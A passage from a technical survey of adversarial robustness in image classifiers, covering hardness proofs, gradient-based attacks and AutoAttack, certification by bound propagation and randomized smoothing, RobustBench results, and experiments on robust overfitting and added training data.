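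Other proofs cover all efficient algorithms but rely on cryptographic assumptions. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one class consists of random strings and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to every efficient algorithm. A bit placed before each string gives its label. Once the adversary sets that bit to 0, an efficient classifier that did better than guessing would break the generator. A secret key makes it possible to tell the classes apart, but *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that the known classifier using the key is efficient only against a constant number of bit flips, because it has to try every possible set of flips.

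They strengthened the result with error-correcting codes, which protect a message more economically than repeated bits do. In the table p is the total number of input bits:

| Task | Assumption | Flips that a known efficient robust classifier tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bits and a label bit | Some class is hard to learn | k, which is less than p/(2b) |
| Generator output or random string | Factoring large numbers is hard | A constant number |
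| Encoded pseudorandom function and a label bit | One-way functions exist | p/8 |
| Codewords or their complements | Learning parity with noise is hard | Order √p |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs at least the assumption that such functions exist. In the last task, which has no label bit, one class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can separate the classes by solving linear equations, and can also generate new examples of each. After the adversary flips some bits at random, the equations no longer hold exactly, and telling the classes apart amounts to learning parity with noise.

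### When every robust network must be large

In those tasks a small robust classifier exists but is hard to find. Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks that have no small robust classifier. Let g be a function from strings to single bits that no polynomial-size circuit can compute much more accurately than guessing. Most functions have this property. An input of class 0 is a 0 followed by an error-correcting encoding of (x, g(x)), and an input of class 1 is a 1 followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − g(x)). Reading the first bit gives perfect standard accuracy.

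We could use a robust classifier to compute g(x) by encoding (x, 0), putting a 0 in front, and applying the classifier. It would output g(x) even when g(x) = 1 and the first bit is therefore wrong. A polynomial-size circuit can simulate a polynomial-size ReLU network whose weights have polynomially many digits. Every robust network for this task must therefore be larger than any polynomial in the input length, although a single connection is enough for standard accuracy. More training data or better optimization can't make a smaller network robust. If size is unlimited, a classifier can be robust by correcting the flipped bits and looking up g(x) in a table.

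A much weaker bound also holds for every task on bit strings. If a classifier reads at most k input bits and uses both labels, an adversary with k flips can set every bit the classifier reads and so produce either label. The classifier's robust risk is therefore 1, so a robust classifier that uses both labels must read more than k bits.

### What the proofs leave open about natural data

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm works for every network. It does not show that the networks people train are hard to check, and Soltanalian says the same about the result on noisy weights. Katz and colleagues settled some robustness questions exactly for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. A learner might also favor networks whose robust loss is easy to compute.

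The hard learning tasks in these proofs are artificial, as Diakonikolas and colleagues say about the earlier cryptographic ones. Photographs may contain fragile features that predict the label, but nobody has shown that predicting it from the remaining features is as hard as breaking a cipher. Bubeck and colleagues think people's apparent robustness suggests that a robust image classifier exists, but it doesn't show whether a training algorithm can find one in reasonable time.

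Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, in their sense, then the task can be used to build a one-way function. The adversary's altered versions of the two classes would form two very different distributions that no efficient algorithm could tell apart, and a one-way function can be built from any such pair. They would be very surprised if image classification could be used to build cryptography, so they suggest that an efficient learning algorithm for natural tasks may exist but has not yet been found. However, their definition of hardness requires a single efficient adversary whose perturbations defeat every efficiently learned classifier. If each classifier for photographs needs its own attack, robust learning could be intractable without yielding a one-way function.

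## Measuring robust loss on trained networks

We can check a network's standard loss on an input by running the network once. Checking its robust loss can take far more runs, and *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* proves that for some simple hypothesis classes, no fixed number of runs is enough to certify robustness. Knowing the network's weights helps, but computing the robust loss exactly is still NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on it.

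An attack searches U(x) for a point that the network mislabels. If it finds one, the robust loss on x is 1, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that point. The loss may still be 1 if the attack finds none, so the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds is a lower bound on the average robust loss.

A certificate is a proof that the network gives every point in U(x) the same label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate by itself shows only that a prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified inputs that the network also labels correctly. The robust loss on these inputs is 0. It may also be 0 on inputs for which a method fails to produce a certificate, so the share of inputs that certified accuracy leaves out is an upper bound on the average robust loss.

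Suppose a network misclassifies 400 of 1,000 test inputs, either unaltered or under attack, and a verification method proves that it classifies 450 others correctly under every allowed perturbation. Its robust accuracy on these 1,000 inputs is then between 45% and 60%. The remaining 150 inputs are undecided because the attack failed on them but the method could not certify them. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter certificate could raise the lower bound.

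The test inputs are also only a sample from the distribution. A share s measured on n inputs has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is about 1.6 percentage points for the 45% and 1.5 for the 60%. Extending each end of the bracket by 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 42% to 63%, which contains the true robust accuracy with a probability of about 95% or more if nobody used the test inputs to train or choose the network. With 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the same shares would give 44% to 61%, and even unlimited test data would leave the 15-point gap between the attack and the certificate.

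### Projected gradient search

The standard attack is the search that adversarial training uses for its inner maximization. It starts at x or at a random point in U(x) and repeats the step

z ← Π( z + α · sign(∇L(θ; z, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input z, α is the step size, and Π replaces any point outside U(x) with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π moves each coordinate back into the range from x_j − r to x_j + r. Because each coordinate has its own limit in this ball, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every coordinate by α. For an ℓ2 ball, the attack follows the gradient, rescaled to length α.

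As an example, the earlier linear classifier with w = (2, 1) is given the input (0.5, −0.4) with label +, r = 0.3 and α = 0.2. Lowering either coordinate raises the loss, so the first step lowers both by 0.2, to (0.3, −0.6), where the margin is 0. The second step leads to (0.1, −0.8), which is outside the ball, so Π moves it back to (0.2, −0.7), the point in the ball with the highest loss.

On a neural network, the search can stop before it finds the highest loss, so the result depends on the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss function. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast adversarial training, one training method reached 51.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 50-step search at r = 8/255, but only 42.43% against a stronger set of attacks.

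### How masked gradients misled the field

A gradient search can also fail because the gradient carries no usable information. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 100 changes neither its predictions nor its robust loss. But if the correct class led by 10 on an input, it now leads by 1,000, and the other classes have probabilities around e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly 0, so the search never leaves its starting point and the network appears perfectly robust on that input.

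Researchers call this effect gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the three kinds of obfuscated gradients they identified and the techniques they used against them:

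| Kind | Typical cause | How an attacker gets a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding pixel values, which has zero gradient almost everywhere | Keep the step when computing the output, but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | A random change to the input before classification | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long optimization that cleans up the input before classification | Change variables so that the gradient bypasses the optimization |

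One way to detect a failing attack is to make r large enough for U(x) to contain every possible image. The attack should then reduce robust accuracy to 0%, since U(x) includes images that the network assigns to other classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading ballots, applied this test to several gradient attacks. One of them left robust accuracy at 16%, which showed that it was failing.

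Many researchers responded by designing adaptive attacks, which target the particular defense under test, but these did not always expose a defense's weaknesses. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defenses they studied, most of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed a fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning by the user. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four:

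- a projected gradient search on the cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size
- a similar search that aims at specific wrong classes and uses a loss built from ratios of score differences
- a search for the smallest change that produces a specific wrong class
- a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses no gradients

Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the ratio in the second attack, so that trick no longer works. The random search can succeed even when gradients are useless.

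Using a variety of attacks matters because different attacks can rank the same networks differently. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack, which searches for any wrong label, with a targeted attack, which aims at specific wrong classes, on ten defended CIFAR-10 networks. The targeted attack gave lower robust accuracies on all ten, by 1.1 to 5.8 points. A network by Alayrac and colleagues had higher robust accuracy than one by Carmon and colleagues under the untargeted attack (62.0% to 60.6%) but lower under the targeted attack (56.3% to 59.5%).

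RobustBench, a public leaderboard, evaluates more than 120 models with AutoAttack at fixed radii and offers over 80 of them for download. It excludes models with random outputs, gradients that are mostly zero, or an optimization loop at test time, the features that made robustness evaluations unreliable in 2018. Because developers may tune a defense to survive a fixed set of attacks, RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

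### Bound propagation

A certificate has to cover all of U(x), so it can't rely on testing points one at a time. Bound propagation computes, for each layer in turn, a region that contains every value the units can take when the input is anywhere in U(x). If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final region, the input is certified.

The simplest regions are intervals. Consider a small network with the score

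f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which predicts + when f is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), f = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the first ReLU lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. So f is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the prediction is + throughout the ball.

At radius 0.3 the intervals are 0.9 to 2.1 and 0 to 1.1. The lower bound on f is −0.2, so the method can't certify the input, even though the true minimum of f in this ball is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the largest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 1.3. For this input, the method certifies only radii below 0.25, although the prediction is safe for all radii below 0.5.

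Such errors can build up over many layers. Tighter methods track how the units depend on each other, but they take more computation. Exact methods remove the error, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) noted that nobody had shown them to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

A cheaper variant tracks only one number per layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these factors, L, is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the input moves a distance t, the vector of scores moves at most Lt, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·Lt. A prediction whose score leads by M is therefore safe within an ℓ2 radius of

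M / (L√2)

For an ordinary network, L is usually so large that this radius is useless. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase distances, so that L is at most 1. Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds on a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but a change to the image of size about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The network with L = 1 had a lead of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

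A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. A common error comes from a numerical method that approaches a layer's largest stretching factor from below. If the method stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

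### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one that is easier to certify. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the base classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier's prediction stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

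R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at 50%, 1 at about 84% and 2.33 at 99%. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 84% of the votes has a certified radius of about 0.5, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

The formula works because noise makes the vote change gradually. Moving the input a distance t shifts the center of the noise by t/σ standard deviations. Whatever the base classifier is, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most t/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most t/σ, so the leading label keeps its lead as long as t is below R. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone, because for some base classifiers with these probabilities, the leading label can change just beyond R.

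Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label and we allow an error probability of 0.1%, the bound is 99.993% and the radius is 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had a standard accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, standard accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

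*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ depend on the input. One smoothed model sets σ, and another classifies the input with that σ. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which σ stays the same and the radius within which the class predicted with that σ stays the same. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by a relative 17.1% over earlier methods and added about 60% to the computation at test time.

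According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by smoothing, with up to 100,000 samples each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. A Lipschitz certificate takes a single run of the network.

### The leading figures in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled RobustBench's results in July 2026. The leading models all use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their means. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The table's results for certificates that hold with certainty come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026), which scaled networks with L = 1 to two billion parameters.

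| Data and perturbation set | Method | Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | at most 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | at most 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | at most 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Certificate | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | at least 81.7% |
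| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 108/255 | Certificate | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | at least 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | Certificate | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | at least 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | Certificate | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | at least 22.4% |

The limits in the robust accuracy column apply to the tested images and do not account for sampling error. The two ImageNet certificates come from separately trained networks.

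Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images, though each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% of images at radius 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification.

The attacked and certified figures in the table come from different networks and mostly from different perturbation sets, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy. The gap between them is still large. On CIFAR-10, the best attacked network has at most 87% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt's certificates cover only 56% of images at the smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Part of this gap may come from failures that AutoAttack misses, and part from the limits that certification places on a network's design.

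Mistakes on unaltered images account for a larger share of the failures on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ setting fails on at least 24.7% of images, and 6.4 percentage points of this are mistakes on unaltered images. The leading ImageNet model fails on at least 37.9%, and 21.2 points of this, more than half of the failures found, come from unaltered images.

### What one robust accuracy leaves out

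A robust accuracy applies to one radius, and the ranking of networks can change with the radius. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, Hu and colleagues compare a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt with AOL, an earlier design:

| Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| AOL | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

LipNeXt leads by 9 points at the smallest radius and trails by 6 at the largest. Reporting results at several radii would reveal such reversals, but many papers report only one, typically 8/255, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which tests four radii.

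The figure also applies to only one kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 36/255, or 0.14, covers only a small region around the center of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, whose corners are 1.74 from the center in ℓ2 distance.

Robust loss doesn't measure how close a failure is to the original input. Two networks can each fail on 40% of images at radius 8/255, even if one fails only beyond 7/255 and the other already fails at 1/255. Some attacks therefore look for the nearest misclassified point instead of any misclassified point within a fixed radius. The distance they find is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, and a certified radius is a lower limit. For an input with a certified radius of 0.2 and a known failure at distance 0.5, the robust loss is 0 at radii up to 0.2, 1 at radii of 0.5 or more, and unknown in between.

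## Training experiments on the gap between standard and robust generalization

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found a robust generalization gap of about 50 points, while the same method left little gap on MNIST. The gap on CIFAR-10 could come from too few images, training for too long, the size or design of the network, or a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data. Researchers have since varied each of these factors.

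### Training on part of a dataset

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. For each subset size and test radius, they took the best test accuracy over several training radii and network sizes, to measure how much data the task needs rather than how well one network performs.

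On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more images under attack than without one. This could happen even if both curves approached their limits at the same speed, because the highest achievable robust accuracy may be lower than the highest achievable standard accuracy. The SVHN result avoids this problem because the dataset is large enough for accuracy to level off, and standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

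The amount of data needed also depends on the network. When Schmidt and colleagues gave their MNIST network a thresholding layer, it needed far fewer images to reach the same robust accuracy, although its original first layer could have learned the same thresholds from data.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely harms test accuracy, even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the step size tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut and then rose to 51.4%, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

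| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Standard test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training a published network, and the final figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs.

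On the first three datasets, standard error fell slightly while robust error rose, so the whole increase in robust error was boundary error. On CIFAR-10, boundary error grew from 29.3% to 38.0%. Standard test error and robust training error both improved, so tracking only those two would not have revealed the rise in robust test error.

Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a weak one-step attack learns to resist only that attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images.

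Early stopping prevents nearly all of the late rise in robust error, but the error that remains is large. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the network with the lowest error. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best network they could have picked using the test set.

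It also changed how researchers compared training methods. TRADES's reported robust error of 43.4% had seemed a clear advance over plain adversarial training, but Rice and colleagues found that it depended on stopping early. When they trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error was 50.6%. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% when stopped at its best point.

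Other remedies for overfitting worked less well. Robust error at the end of training was 48.8% with random patches of the images masked, 49.1% with pairs of images blended, and at least 53% with large weights penalized. Networks of every width got worse late in training, but very wide networks had lower robust test error than moderately wide ones, so excess network size doesn't explain the overfitting.

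These results show that a lower robust training error can come with a higher robust risk in practice, as the theorems on RERM allow. They don't show that the isolated errors in those proofs cause this. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews several other explanations, including the influence of particular adversarial examples, the stability of the training process, and the complexity of the functions that robust networks must represent.

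Fitting the training data robustly does not always harm robust generalization. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyzes a two-layer vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to images. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation radius is small enough, the robust training loss can approach zero while robust test error stays low. This no longer holds at larger radii. The proof covers a much simpler network than those on the leaderboards, although experiments on synthetic and real data agreed with its predictions.

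### Adding unlabeled images

If too little data causes the gap, more images should narrow it. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabeled images.
3. Train a robust network on both sets.

One experiment added 500,000 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. The new images came from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and a classifier picked those most likely to belong to the ten classes. Robust accuracy at radius 8/255 rose from 55.4% for TRADES to 62.5%, and standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Boundary error therefore fell by only 2.3 points, from 29.5% to 27.2%, and two thirds of the gain in robust accuracy came from fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

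The additional images also raised certified accuracy, which a failing attack cannot inflate. With randomized smoothing, the share of test images certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Robust training was still necessary, since an ordinary network trained on the same enlarged set had 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

SVHN allowed a comparison between guessed and true labels, since its 531,000 extra training images already have labels that Carmon and colleagues could hide. At radius 4/255 the results were:

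| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same and 531,000 with guessed labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same and 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Guessed labels produced a gain of 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for true labels. Most of the gain here came from a drop in boundary error, from 19.4% to 11.1%. The network therefore needed more example inputs but hardly any more information about their labels. This matches the Gaussian model, in which unlabeled inputs can supply the additional data that robustness requires.

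Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain the effect by bounding robust risk with two terms:

R_U(h; D) ≤ Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ] + R(h; D)

The bound holds because if h mislabels z, then either h mislabels x or its prediction changes between x and z. The first term is the prediction-change risk defined earlier, which measures stability. It involves no labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabeled inputs. The second term is standard risk. Unlike the exact split into standard risk and boundary error, this bound counts an input twice if h is both wrong and unstable there.

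The bound doesn't guarantee that unlabeled data will help, because its first term is an average over the distribution and the learner sees only a sample. For the classes on which RERM fails, a classifier can be stable on every input in a sample and unstable on nearly all others. Unlabeled data help when there are enough of them to bring the average over the sample close to the average over the distribution.

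To test the idea, Zhai and colleagues hid most of CIFAR-10's labels. On labeled images they used ordinary adversarial training, and on unlabeled ones they penalized any change from the network's own current answer:

| Labeled images | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 60.5% | 33.5% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 73.8% | 37.5% |
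| 10,000 | 40,000 | 73.4% | 42.5% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 85.4% | 50.0% |

With 10,000 labels, adding the unlabeled images raised robust accuracy by 5 points, compared with the 12.5 points that labeling every image would have added. With 5,000 labels, the gain was 3 points out of a possible 19.5. Standard accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from stability, as intended. The robust figures come from a seven-step search, so a stronger attack might lower them. On MNIST, where robust accuracy was already above 96%, the gains were below half a point.

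The small number of labels limited this experiment because a network trained on 10,000 labels is often wrong. Carmon and colleagues guessed labels with a classifier that was about 96% accurate. They also found that training with 8,000 labels and 500,000 unlabeled images beat robust training on all 50,000 labeled images.

The benefit depends on how many images researchers add and which ones they choose. In Carmon and colleagues' tests, 100,000 images gave about half the benefit of 500,000, and adding images still helped when half of them were irrelevant. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that a new selection of 500,000 images from the same collection raised robust accuracy by another 0.7 points, but using a million brought no further improvement. As researchers take more images from such a collection, a smaller share of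 them belongs to CIFAR-10's classes.

### Adding generated images

Image generators can produce relevant images in any number. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained robust networks on CIFAR-10 together with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so networks with more images didn't train for longer. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at radius 8/255:

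| Generated images | At the best epoch on validation images | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by 9 points when no generated images are used, and it disappears with about 500,000 of them. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs left the final robust accuracy at about 45%. So the harm from long training on this dataset comes from repeating a small set of images, not from adversarial training itself.

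Image quality also matters. A million images made in 20 steps gave 63.4%. The same number made in 5 steps, which look much less like real images, gave 57.8%, still better than using none.

The diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so the images it generated contain no new observations. In the Gaussian model, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that generates artificial examples first. On CIFAR-10, however, adding the generated images raised the result by 9 points, so the original images supported more robustness than direct adversarial training achieved. The small size of CIFAR-10 is therefore only part of the explanation, because direct adversarial training also uses its data inefficiently. A diffusion model may help because its design includes useful assumptions about images.

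As with Carmon and colleagues' unlabeled images, most of the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from higher standard accuracy. In a comparison at the best epoch, training with 20 million generated images raised robust accuracy by 9.1 points and standard accuracy by 6.9, so boundary error fell by only 2.3 points.

### Larger networks and more computation

As Wang and colleagues added generated images to the training set, robust accuracy on that set fell while robust test accuracy rose. Beyond 500,000 images, the network was too small to make full use of the extra data. Their best robust test accuracy, 70.7%, came from a larger network trained with 50 million generated images.

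Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with both factors. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss under attack with the formula

loss = A/(number of parameters)^α + B/(number of images)^β + E

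The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With good images, the best network size and the best dataset size both grow roughly as the square root of the computing budget. A hundred times more computation should therefore go into a network about ten times larger and about ten times more images.

The fit implied that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With a larger budget and 300 million different generated images, they reached 73.7%.

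The same fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extrapolates the curve by a factor of up to a billion. The limit also applies only to one family of networks and one training recipe. A better architecture or training method would have its own curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for both. In July 2026, the leading robust accuracy on this benchmark was 75.3%, only 1.6 points above their result, and came from a network with the same architecture.

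### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 set of Carmon and colleagues, standard accuracy was 89.7% for the robust network and 96.4% for the ordinary one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a survey of 18 ImageNet networks, found a similar pattern. On the curve it fitted to the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the average change needed to fool a network shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the curve can't show that accuracy itself reduces robustness.

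TRADES gives a more direct measurement. Wang and colleagues varied only β, the weight it puts on stability:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 63.2% |

Between 2 and 5, each one-point gain in robust accuracy comes with a 1.3-point loss in standard accuracy. Above 5, both accuracies fall. These results show a trade-off for a particular network and dataset, but they don't establish whether it would persist with more data or a better method.

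Results over several years show that both accuracies can improve together. All of these networks were trained for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255:

| Source | Added images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 29.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabeled | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2% |
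| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0% |

The last two robust accuracies come from AutoAttack and the first three from weaker attacks, so the true improvement is probably larger. TRADES increased robustness but lowered standard accuracy, while every later step raised both. The gap in standard accuracy between robust networks and the best ordinary networks, which are close to 100%, has shrunk but not closed.

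The construction of Tsipras and colleagues suggests that such a cost may be inherent, but it needs an adversary who can make inputs from different classes look alike. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible on real datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class:

| Dataset | 2r, where r is the usual radius according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images |
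|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |

Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes. The training distances for Restricted ImageNet and SVHN exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. Every distance in the table is more than 2r, so the perturbation sets of differently labeled images don't overlap. This would also be true for Restricted ImageNet at the radius the leaderboard uses for ImageNet, 4/255 (0.016).

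Yang and colleagues proved that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has perfect standard and robust accuracy. For example, if the classes are 0.212 apart and r = 0.031, an altered image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier's scores also change gradually with the input, so a neural network could plausibly represent them.

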